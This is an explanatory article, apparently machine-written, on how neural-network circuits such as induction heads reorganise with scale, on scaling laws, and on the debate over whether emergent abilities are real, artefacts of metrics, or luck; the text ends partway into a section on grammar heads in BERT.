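# How the internal pathways of neural networks change with scale, and why the changes are hard to predict

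## What is a pathway inside a neural network, and when has it reorganised?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training changes these values in small steps to bring the function's output closer to a target, which for a language model is the next piece of a text. A language model's average error falls smoothly as developers add parameters, text and computing power, but individual abilities improve less regularly. One model may fail almost every problem of a certain type while a larger one solves most of them, and information may also take a different route through the larger network. Researchers disagree about how often this happens, what causes it, and how much of it experiments on small models can predict.

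### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a network design that dates from 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each position in the text has its own running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to that vector instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, write this as a sum. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the running vector after layer k is

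hₖ = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + … + (Attnₖ + MLPₖ)

where h₀ is the token's initial vector, and Attn and MLP stand for what the two types of component in each layer add.

Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes weights over the positions up to that point, then adds a weighted mixture of their contents to the running vector. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer transforms the vector at each position separately, and several studies connect these layers with the recall of facts. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

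A pathway is the chain of components through which information flows from input to output on a given task. Each layer adds to the output of earlier layers rather than overwriting it, so an attention head in layer 30 can use what a head in layer 2 wrote, with or without a contribution from the layers between them. The number of possible routes is therefore enormous. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from 2022, had 5,120 heads, with 64 in each of its 80 layers.

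### Circuits

A circuit is a pathway made up of a small set of components that researchers have found by experiment to account for most of a behaviour. In a diagram of a circuit, the nodes are attention heads, MLP layers or features (directions in the activations that each represent a recognisable concept), and the arrows show how information flows between them.

The standard example of a pathway completes a repeated sequence. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a language model will usually continue with "sat". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes the two attention heads that do this in small models. The first head copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of "sat" also holds information about "cat". When the model reaches the second "cat", the other head gives most of its attention weight to that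 position and raises the score of the token there, "sat". Together, the heads apply the rule "if B followed A before, predict B after A". Unlike a table of memorised phrases, this rule works on random tokens that never occurred together in training.

Few circuits are this tidy. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour, and redundant routes often account for part of the rest.

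### Three kinds of evidence

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations (the numbers in its internal vectors). High accuracy means that the information is present, but later layers may not use it. The probe may instead be reading a correlated property, such as word frequency. A sufficiently flexible probe can even fit noise, so careful studies train a second probe on random labels and compare the two accuracies. If a probe works better on a large model than on a small one, the information is easier to read in the large model, but the pathway to the output may be the same in both.

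Showing that a network uses a component requires an intervention. In an ablation, researchers remove a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average value, then observe how the network's behaviour changes. This method can understate a component's role. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe "backup heads" that are normally idle on a task and take over when another head fails. In one measurement they cite, the backup replaced about 70 per cent of the lost contribution, so the ablation showed only the remaining 30 per cent. Two models of different sizes with the same main route can therefore respond differently to the same ablation if one has more backup.

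Activation patching is more selective. To find where a model handles the landmark in "The Colosseum is in", researchers proceed as follows:

1. They run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
2. They run it on "The Colosseum is in", overwriting one chosen activation with the saved one.
3. They check whether the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. They repeat this for every component of interest.

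Both prompts are English sentences about the location of a landmark, so whatever changes the answer must deal with the landmark itself.

Copying from a run with the right answer into a run with a wrong one tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. If a behaviour needs two components at once, restoring only one achieves nothing, but corrupting either one destroys the behaviour. If either component is enough on its own, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but corrupting only one does not destroy it. Understanding a circuit therefore takes several experiments. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, sets a demanding standard: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the result holds on new examples.

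### Scaling laws and what they average over

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relates a model's error to its scale. The most widely used form comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the pretraining loss, the average error in predicting the next token. For each token, the error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next.
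- N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss of an ideal predictor. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable.
- A/N^a is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size. The constant A sets how large this term is and the exponent a sets how fast it shrinks.
- B/D^b is the extra loss that comes from limited training on limited data, with B and b in the same roles.

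In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the original data points and found that the published constants fitted them badly, because the fitting software had stopped too early and the printed values were too coarsely rounded. Their own fit gives E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37. With these values, each doubling of the number of parameters cuts the size term by about a fifth at any model size, and the formula has no threshold at which a model changes in kind.

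Predictions from a smooth scaling curve can still be uncertain. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and searched for alternative constants that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. When these alternatives were extrapolated far beyond the data, their predictions of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that scaling laws hold from 4 million parameters upwards, but only for carefully tuned models. They found no usable law with 4 or 16 training configurations per size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one. An apparent break between two sizes may therefore only reflect poor tuning of one of the models.

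Even if we knew the loss curve exactly, we could not tell from it when individual skills appear, because the loss is an average over an enormous variety of predictions. If a thousand skills each switched on suddenly, but at different scales, the average would still decline in steps too small to see. Barez and colleagues therefore warn that a flat stretch in the aggregate curve is not evidence that nothing has changed inside the network.

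Three claims are easily confused: that an ability jumped, that the mechanism behind it changed, and that nobody could have predicted the jump. An influential definition from 2022 links the first and third. Under it, an ability is emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, and the inference is that extrapolating from small models could not have predicted it. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) would reserve the word for cases where a new internal organisation permits a simpler description of the system, whether or not the change is abrupt. On their view, a jump in a test score is little evidence of emergence unless researchers also examine the model's internal organisation.

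### Four things that can change

The repeated-sequence circuit can illustrate four kinds of change. Only three of them, relocation, addition and replacement, count as reorganisation, which is a change to the set of components that carry a behaviour or to how they carry it.

| Change | In the example | What experiments would find |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening: the same circuit has a larger effect | The same two heads raise the score of "sat" further | Ablating these heads does more damage than before, and no new component matters |
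| Relocation: the same algorithm runs on other components | Different heads do the copying and the matching | The effects of ablation and patching move elsewhere, but the steps are the same |
| Addition: a new route works beside the old one | The network has also memorised the phrase "the cat sat on the mat" | Ablating the two heads leaves part of the ability intact |
| Replacement: one algorithm takes over from another | The network relies on memorised phrases alone | Ablating the old heads has no effect, and the output depends on different information |

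Real cases are usually harder to classify. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on a matching task. In saved copies from throughout training, they cut the direct connection from the first-layer heads to the output but kept what those heads passed to the second layer. The cut raised the error early in training but not towards the end. The direct route had lost its role as the two-layer circuit took over, which looks like replacement. However, the experiment does not establish what the early route computed, and the suggestion that it used simple word associations is a conjecture.

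Researchers can measure a reorganisation when two networks share a layout. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared models that write from left to right with versions retrained to fill in masked words in any order. For each model, they ranked the internal connections by estimated influence on the answer and kept the top 1,000, using only problems that both models solved. The models differed in training rather than scale, but the same method can be used to study scale. In one pair of 7-billion-parameter models, the overlap they report works out at about 320 shared connections on a task of identifying who received an object. On an arithmetic puzzle, the overlap was only about 16 connections and the average depth of the influential components moved from layer 16.5 to layer 4.8, a large internal change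 even though both models solved the problems.

The two measures do not always agree. On a task of filling in missing phrases, the same pair shared about 370 connections, more than on the first task, but the average depth fell from layer 13.7 to layer 3.8. We also can't tell relocation from replacement by low overlap alone, since both bring new connections into use. To tell them apart, we have to work out what the components compute.

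Comparing models of different sizes is harder still. Head 5 in layer 3 of a small model has no counterpart in a model with twice as many layers, so every component is trivially new. A pathway has therefore relocated between sizes only if something else has changed, such as its relative depth or how its functions are divided among the heads.

### Which axis, and which measure?

Scale can mean parameters, training data, or training compute, which is roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations for N parameters and D training tokens. Training time within one model is a separate variable. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) presented an early scaling law with one term for model size and another for the number of training steps. Researchers can follow one set of components through training by saving copies of the network, called checkpoints. Finished models of different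 sizes are separate networks, with no intermediate stages between them. Most evidence that circuits form abruptly comes from checkpoints of a single model, so it does not by itself support claims about scaling, most of which concern families of models.

Loss can also serve as an axis, and it orders models differently than parameter count does. With the refitted constants, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens should reach a loss of about 1.97, and so should one with 30 billion parameters trained on about 5 trillion tokens. Lourie and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that models with equal loss have equal capabilities if their training data is the same. That finding does not show whether the models use the same internal pathways.

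A change is abrupt only if it is narrow relative to the range examined. In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, the repeated-sequence circuit formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. In a run of 1.4 trillion tokens, a window of that width would be less than 0.2 per cent of the total, but on a logarithmic axis that starts at a million tokens, it is one doubling out of about twenty. When researchers compare models of different sizes, the gaps between those sizes can be wider than the change itself. Krakauer and colleagues cite a test of three-digit addition on which a 6-billion-parameter model scored 1 per cent, a 13-billion-parameter model 8 per cent and a 175-billion-parameter model 80 per cent. The rise may have been sudden or gradual, since there was no model between the last two, which differ thirteenfold in size.

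Whether a change looks abrupt depends as much on the measure as on the axis. Accuracy that gives credit only for a fully correct answer can jump while the probability of the correct answer rises steadily. A circuit may also grow gradually for a long time while an older mechanism still determines the output, and the test score then jumps when the new circuit becomes dominant. That change would look abrupt in the test score but gradual in a measure of the circuit.

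## Are sudden jumps in ability real, a product of measurement, or luck?

The dispute over sudden jumps has mostly been about test scores, with little evidence from inside the models. It began when Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of published cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if it was absent in small models and present in large ones, and identified such abilities by scores that stayed near random up to some critical scale and were clearly better beyond it. Later researchers have attributed this pattern to the rules for scoring answers, thresholds in pretraining loss, and luck in individual training runs.

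### The cases from 2022

One case is MMLU, a test of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) reports scores for four sizes of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. The three smaller models, listed as having 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, scored 25.9, 24.9 and 26.0 per cent, where guessing gives 25. The largest, with 175 billion, scored 43.9 per cent. A different model with only 11 billion parameters, but with extra training on other question-answering data, scored higher than all four, at 48.9 per cent.

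Another case is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-3 did no better than chance even at 175 billion parameters, and neither did Chinchilla. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, suggested that the model's left-to-right design might be the reason and proposed building a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Google's PaLM, also a left-to-right model, later beat chance at 540 billion parameters, with about eight times GPT-3's training compute. Greater scale was therefore enough to beat chance without changing the left-to-right design, but this could not be predicted from the earlier models' flat scores.

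Wei and colleagues thought these sizes could vary between models. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, PaLM beat chance at 62 billion parameters. GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA stayed near chance on the same tasks, although both had more than twice as many parameters. They suggest several possible reasons, including better training data and differences in design.

Wei and colleagues also checked whether the scoring rules had caused the jumps. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers improved among small models whose scores stayed near chance, so the scores missed some of the progress. But three tasks still showed a jump under scores that give partial credit. Jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tests, where no long answer has to be right in every part. They therefore regarded scoring as an incomplete explanation.

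### How steady improvement can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that scoring explains much more than that. Their argument runs as follows:

1. On a given task, suppose that the average loss per token falls smoothly as models grow, for example as ℓ = (c/N)^k, where N is the number of parameters and c and k are positive constants.
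2. The model then gives the correct token a probability of p = e^(−ℓ), which rises smoothly towards 1.
3. If an answer has n tokens and errors are independent, the whole answer is right with probability p^n.
4. A researcher who counts only fully correct answers will plot p^n. One who counts wrong tokens will plot n(1 − p), which changes in direct proportion to p.

For an answer of ten tokens, the numbers are:

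| Probability that a token is right | Loss per token | Expected wrong tokens | Probability that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

From the first row to the last, the probability of a correct token rises by less than a quarter, but the score rises more than eightfold. A model that gets half of all tokens right (p = 0.5) would get only about one answer in a thousand entirely right.

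In this model, a longer answer shifts the rise to larger networks without making it steeper when size is plotted on a logarithmic scale. Going from one token to ten multiplies the total loss by ten, which has the same effect as shrinking every network by a constant factor. Since every family of models has a largest member, the graph for a long answer may stay flat until a single high point at the end.

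GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition, about 1, 8 and 80 per cent at 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters, provide a rough check of the argument. If it holds, the loss over a whole answer is the negative logarithm of the score, which gives 4.6, 2.5 and 0.22. With each doubling of parameters, this loss falls by a factor of about 1.7 between the first two models and 1.9 between the last two, so one smooth curve comes close to all three scores. The curve is steeper than the refitted scaling law for general text, in which a doubling divides the size term by only about 1.3, so researchers could not have told from the pretraining loss alone how fast addition was improving.

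Multiple-choice tests have a different kind of threshold. A model gets a point if it gives the highest probability to the right option, and nothing otherwise. Suppose its probability for the right option rises from 0.20 to 0.32 while a wrong option stays at 0.30. The score changes from 0 to 1 when the right option passes 0.30, and no earlier or later improvement affects it.

Small tests can also hide a weak ability. A model that can solve one problem in 500 will score zero on a test of 100 problems about 82 per cent of the time.

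### Tests on GPT-3, BIG-Bench and image models

Schaeffer and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-3 on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When they counted only fully correct answers, accuracy on longer answers showed the familiar jump as model size increased. They then rescored the same outputs by the number of tokens that needed to be added, deleted or changed to correct them, and performance improved smoothly with size. When they generated more test problems, every model scored above chance even on fully correct answers.

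Rescoring the same outputs isolates the effect of the metric. It is weaker evidence that nothing changed suddenly with size, because results from four model sizes cannot show what happens between them. Schaeffer and colleagues list the sizes as 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, which makes the largest model 26 times the size of the next largest. Hendrycks and colleagues had earlier given larger figures for OpenAI's three smaller models.

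Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a constant probability per token is also a simplification. *A survey on GPT-3* (2022) lists the largest model's scores as 80.4 per cent on three-digit addition, 25.5 per cent on four-digit addition and 9.3 per cent on five-digit addition. If the model were equally likely to get each digit right whatever the length of the sum, its four-digit score would be about 75 per cent. So it gets individual digits wrong more often in longer sums, and the scoring rule does not explain why.

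Schaeffer and colleagues looked for jumps in published BIG-Bench results by dividing the total change in score by the typical change from one model size to the next. By this automatic measure, at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible jumps. They also found that more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities Jason Wei had labelled by hand appeared under just two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics, because a widely used metric will account for more of the jumps whatever their cause.

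Next, they rescored tasks on which LaMDA had jumped under multiple-choice grading. They used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, counting the right option as 1 and the others as 0. This score changes continuously with the model's probabilities, and the jumps disappeared when they used it.

Partial credit does not always avoid the problem. In simulations, Schaeffer and colleagues found that ROUGE-L-Sum, a score for overlap with reference texts, falls sharply when the error rate per token rises only from 5 to 10 per cent. This weakens Wei and colleagues' own check, which used ROUGE-type scores. Researchers can also search some 88,000 combinations of about 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families, and a few will resemble jumps by chance.

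In their last experiments, Schaeffer and colleagues produced jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images with an error below a fixed limit, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. Transformers that classified handwritten characters improved steadily on single characters, but appeared to jump when they earned a point only for getting several characters in a row right. The choice of metric alone can therefore create a jump. Other jumps may have other causes, and Schaeffer and colleagues state that they do not rule out emergent abilities in language models.

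### Abilities that stay at chance until the loss is low

A smooth curve is useful only if it measures the ability in question. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) objected in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that a Brier score can improve even when a model has learned nothing about the questions. On a test with four options per question, each right equally often, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 0.25 has a score of 0.75. Lower is better, so the second model looks twice as good, but neither has connected any question to its answer. A model would have to score below 0.75 to show that it had.

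Du and colleagues applied this standard to the four tasks on which LaMDA's jumps had disappeared, and calculated that only the largest model had beaten its baseline. This result is tentative because they had to guess how Schaeffer and colleagues had rescaled the scores. Even if it is wrong, a continuous curve can still contain a practically important jump where it crosses the baseline from below, as *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) notes.

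Du and colleagues plotted ability against pretraining loss instead of size. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 datasets. They trained three of the models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on between 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens each, and tracked their progress with checkpoints roughly every 43 billion tokens.

On eight datasets, including tests of reading comprehension and common sense, scores improved from the start. On the other four, all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually. These four are MMLU, a similar Chinese test called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. If L is the pretraining loss and η the threshold, Du and colleagues describe the score above chance as

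- 0 when L is at or above η
- f(L) when L is below η, where f(L) increases as L falls.

On MMLU and C-Eval, they found the same pattern in the probability of the correct option, which is a continuous measure, so a discontinuous metric cannot be the whole explanation on those two tests. For the word problems, they reported only the share of exactly correct answers, so the scoring could still explain the pattern there.

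Both groups could be right about the same test. Schaeffer and colleagues disputed near-instant transitions, while the curves in this experiment have a corner and then climb gradually. The evidence for the corner comes only from checkpoints of three models, because the 28 smaller models that Du and colleagues trained separately stayed close to chance on all four tests. Still, the three models share a threshold, even though the largest is 21 times the size of the smallest. That threshold, 2.2, applies only to this mixture of text and this way of splitting it into tokens.

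*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a similar pattern on an artificial recall task. Models of different sizes began to succeed at about the same loss, though the larger ones did so after fewer training examples. On one measure, the smallest model began to succeed at a slightly higher loss than the others.

### Hundreds of runs at one size

A point on a scaling graph usually comes from a single training run. Repeating the run with the same settings but a different seed (the random number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data) may give a different result. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* by training small transformers on addition, using 200 seeds at every size.

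Zhao and colleagues trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. To make the task easier, they wrote each sum backwards, with markers to keep the digits aligned. They varied width and depth separately. One set of models had 6 layers with 1 to 12 attention heads per layer, and the other had 1 to 12 layers with 8 heads per layer.

At many sizes, the results were bimodal, with some runs handling the longer sums well, others failing, and few in between. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the average score and the share of runs that got at least 20 per cent of the sums right rose more evenly. So the typical outcome can change suddenly even when the odds of success change gradually.

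One change in the odds of success was abrupt. No two-layer model did well on the longer sums, but some three-layer models did. When Zhao and colleagues varied width instead, the smallest models to succeed had two heads per layer. They interpret these sizes as the minimum capacity for the task. Models had to be larger before most runs succeeded, so someone who trained one model per size would probably overestimate the minimum.

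*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve with fewer than a certain number of layers, and presents it as a counterexample to the claim that emergence is a mirage. This minimum is a real threshold whatever the metric, so thresholds in size can exist. But the example does not show that the minimum for any of the abilities in the 2022 survey was near the size at which researchers first saw that ability.

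Zhao and colleagues also trained models to count from one number to another, using 250 random seeds per model size. The training sequences had up to 30 numbers, and the test sequences had 60. In four-layer models, the average score first fell as the models became wider, then rose. But among runs that got at least half of the test right, scores improved steadily with width. The average fell because fewer runs succeeded, which could not have been seen from one run per size.

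Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the two groups were a product of scoring. For each answer, they took the loss on its worst token, which varies continuously, and averaged these losses over the test. The results still formed two groups. A critic could object that picking out the worst token is nonlinear, and Schaeffer and colleagues objected to nonlinear metrics as well as discontinuous ones. Zhao and colleagues chose this measure because mistakes are rare and an average over all tokens would hide them.

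That criticism does not apply to their experiment on MMLU, where they used ordinary loss. Training large models from scratch many times would have cost too much, so they started from Alibaba's already trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then continued training on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They report 80 restarts for each mixture, but their appendix gives 20 for the series of mixtures with the larger model.

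| Model | MMLU share of the mixture | Result across restarts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 5% | Most score near 0% |
| 0.5 billion parameters | 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| 0.5 billion parameters | More than 20% | All around 25% or above |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 10% | All around 25% or above |

In the smaller model with 10 per cent MMLU data, the loss on MMLU answers also had two peaks. Zhao and colleagues obtained a p-value below 0.001 on Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results is from the closest distribution with a single peak. The general language-modelling loss across the 80 restarts had only one peak. Models could therefore have almost the same overall loss and still differ greatly on one task.

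The two groups differed mostly in how they handled the format. Models near 0 per cent failed to give a valid option letter, and those at 25 per cent gave valid letters but did no better than guessing. The experiment therefore tests whether models have learned to answer multiple-choice questions at all, and only partly tests their knowledge. Format is unlikely to fully explain the MMLU scores, since Du and colleagues used a similar prompt for a reading test on which scores rose from the start.

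Resetting the top of a finished model is also an imperfect substitute for training from scratch. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It reports a similar role for chance across ten complete training runs at each of several sizes of Pythia, a family of open models.

Luck can affect the overall loss as well. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports eight runs of one language model that differed only in their starting weights and data order. Five reached a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) between 19.0 and 19.7. The other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. If one of those three had been the only run at its size, researchers might have attributed its high perplexity to the model's size.

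### Four sizes with one run each

A small calculation shows what luck does to a scaling graph. Suppose that models of four sizes have success probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, that each run either succeeds or fails completely, and that a team trains one model per size. With F for failure and S for success, from the smallest model to the largest, the possible results are:

| What the graph shows | Patterns | Probability |
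|---|---|---|
| A single clean jump | FSSS, FFSS or FFFS | 54% |
| A zigzag or drop, where a model fails although a smaller one succeeded | The 11 remaining patterns | 39% |
| No change | FFFF or SSSS | 8% |

The pattern FFSS, for example, has a probability of 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.23. Although the chance of success rises by the same amount at every step, the team will see a clean jump more often than not. If a second team repeats the work and also sees a clean jump, the two jumps will be in different places 65 per cent of the time.

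Only more runs at each size reduce the noise from random seeds. With 10 runs per size, the standard error of each success rate is about 0.14, not much less than the 0.2 difference between one size and the next. With 200 runs, it is about 0.03. Using the same seed at every size does not help, because the starting weights of a large network have no meaningful relation to those of a small one.

Luck is a weaker explanation for the MMLU scores in the 2022 survey. GPT-3, Gopher (an earlier model from DeepMind) and Chinchilla all scored near chance with roughly 10 billion parameters or fewer, and well above it with 70 to 280 billion. Three families would rarely agree like this if luck had determined success in both size ranges. There were no models to test between roughly 10 and 70 billion parameters, so the odds of success may still have risen gradually there.

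### What scores reveal about mechanisms

Each side's evidence supports a narrower claim than the debate suggests. Wei and colleagues documented many tests on which small models scored near chance and larger ones did not. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that common scoring rules can make steady gains look like jumps, and that some well-known examples become smooth under a different rule. Du and colleagues found that performance on two exam tests stayed at chance for a period, even under a continuous measure. Zhao and colleagues showed that near the size where a task becomes learnable, the result of one training run is a poor predictor of the next.

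These findings are compatible. *From Approximation to Emergence* similarly argues that metrics or mixtures of tasks partly explain many reported jumps, while others are real transitions that occur as models grow or train longer. Part of the remaining disagreement is about the definition of "emergent". *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether the term should still apply to an ability that improves smoothly on a finer metric. Neither answer explains the mechanism, because all four groups drew their conclusions from outputs and losses and did not trace circuits.

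Scores can rise smoothly with scale even when the underlying mechanism changes completely. Suppose a small model adds numbers by recalling similar examples and gets 80 per cent of digits right, while a large model follows a general procedure and gets 99 per cent right. If models of intermediate size use the procedure on a gradually larger share of problems as they grow, accuracy per digit will climb steadily from 80 to 99 per cent.

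Conversely, accuracy can jump when a circuit has only strengthened, without any reorganisation. Suppose a circuit raises the right token's score to just below that of a wrong token, so the model always outputs the wrong one. In a slightly larger model, the same circuit has slightly more effect, and the right token scores highest. Accuracy on that kind of problem goes from zero to perfect, although the model uses the same steps as before.

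Zhao and colleagues came closest to observing a difference in mechanism when they trained small transformers to turn statements into questions by moving an auxiliary verb to the front. The correct question for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" begins with "Does", the auxiliary from the main clause. A model that always moves the first auxiliary begins with "Doesn't". Every question in the training data fitted both rules, so only the test sentences could reveal which rule a model was following.

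Each configuration had 80 training runs with different random seeds. In one comparison, 90 per cent of the statements in an accompanying copying task had a structure that favours the correct rule. Three-layer models clustered around 70 per cent on the test. Most six-layer models scored 100 per cent, but some scored 0 because they had learned to apply the wrong rule consistently.

So networks of the same size, trained on the same kind of data, ended up following different rules. A researcher who compared one three-layer model with one six-layer model could have found either rule in the larger one and attributed it to scale. Comparisons of circuits carry the same risk. To show that scale changed a pathway, researchers need to train models from several seeds at each size and find a larger difference between sizes than between seeds.

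## What changes inside a model when it gains an ability?

To find out whether a new ability came with a new circuit, researchers compare checkpoints of one model from just before and just after it gained the ability. They have done this most thoroughly for induction heads, for attention to grammar in the language model BERT, and for some simple text-completion tasks in the Pythia models. In all three cases, over a short stretch of training, certain attention heads began to attend to the words the task depends on.

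### Induction heads

The most studied example is a circuit of two attention heads that completes "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" with "sat". Researchers call the second head an induction head.

An attention head determines how much to attend to each position by comparing a query, computed from the current position, with a key computed from each available position. Here the query at the second "cat" has to match the key at "sat". A key computed from the word "sat" alone contains no information about the word "cat", so a head in an earlier layer must copy that information into the position of "sat". The circuit therefore needs two layers of attention, and a one-layer transformer of ordinary width cannot form it.

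Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through one training run each, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. To measure how much a model gains from context, they subtracted its loss on the 500th token of a text from its loss on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this gap rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 within a narrow window of training and then stayed there. A gap of 0.4 means that the typical probability of the right token is about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50.

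Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump, a short stretch in which the loss fell faster again. Because the loss averages over all text, a visible bump means many predictions changed at once. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, the models became better at finishing the repeated name "Dursleys". They became worse at predicting "Potter" in "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. An induction head would produce this mistake. The one-layer model had no bump, no induction heads and little gain from context.

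Timing alone does not establish a cause. Models may learn at this point to combine heads across layers in general, which would allow many circuits to form at once. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. In their "smeared key" models, each head can blend the key at position j with the key before it:

k′ⱼ = σ(α)kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))kⱼ₋₁

Here α is a number the head learns, and σ converts it to a value between 0 and 1. The key at "sat" can now contain "cat" without help from another head. With this change, one-layer models also went through the transition, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. Barez and colleagues point out that this experiment intervenes on the circuit's formation, which ablating a finished model cannot do.

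Olsson and colleagues also removed heads from small trained models. In models without MLP layers, almost all of the gain from context came from induction heads. They did not run ablations on their full-scale models, for which they had only about 15 checkpoints each. They rated their own evidence as follows:

| Models | Induction heads contribute to the gain from context | Induction heads account for most of it |
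|---|---|---|
| Small, attention layers only | Strong, causal | Strong, causal |
| Small, with MLP layers | Strong, causal | Medium, causal |
| Large | Medium, correlational and mechanistic | Medium, correlational |

Later work partly fills the gap for larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing all induction heads reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

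Olsson and colleagues' measure of in-context learning tracks a different ability from accuracy on worked examples, so their result does not extend to everything researchers call in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested 12 models on tasks with ten worked examples in the prompt. Accuracy depended mostly on function vector heads, whose outputs encode which task the examples demonstrate. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads but keeping the strongest function vector heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads did.

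In seven Pythia models, induction heads formed abruptly around step 1,000 of 143,000, while function vector heads appeared around step 16,000 and strengthened gradually until the end of training. Many of the latter had behaved like induction heads earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction helps a model develop function vector heads, but they did not test this by blocking induction during training.

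Even where the induction ability persists, the heads behind it change. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tracked three models that each use about 1 billion parameters per token. The induction circuit appeared within the first 0.3 to 2 per cent of training, but of all the heads in either the early or the final set, only about a third were in both. This figure overstates how much the circuit relocated. Some heads that no longer passed the test for induction still mattered when Xu removed them, because they had taken over the step of finding earlier copies of the current token.

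Which heads become induction heads also depends on chance. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) reports three runs of a baseline model with 144 attention heads. Across them, 12 heads became induction heads, each in only one run.

No special batch of data seems to trigger the abrupt formation of induction heads. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that the training examples that contributed most to these heads were spread evenly over training. The circuit kept developing even when 95 per cent of the examples in the critical window were masked.

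### Grammar in BERT

BERT is a transformer that learns to fill in masked words from the text on both sides. Trained BERT models contain attention heads that specialise in grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) tracked when these heads form and when the model gets better at judging grammar.

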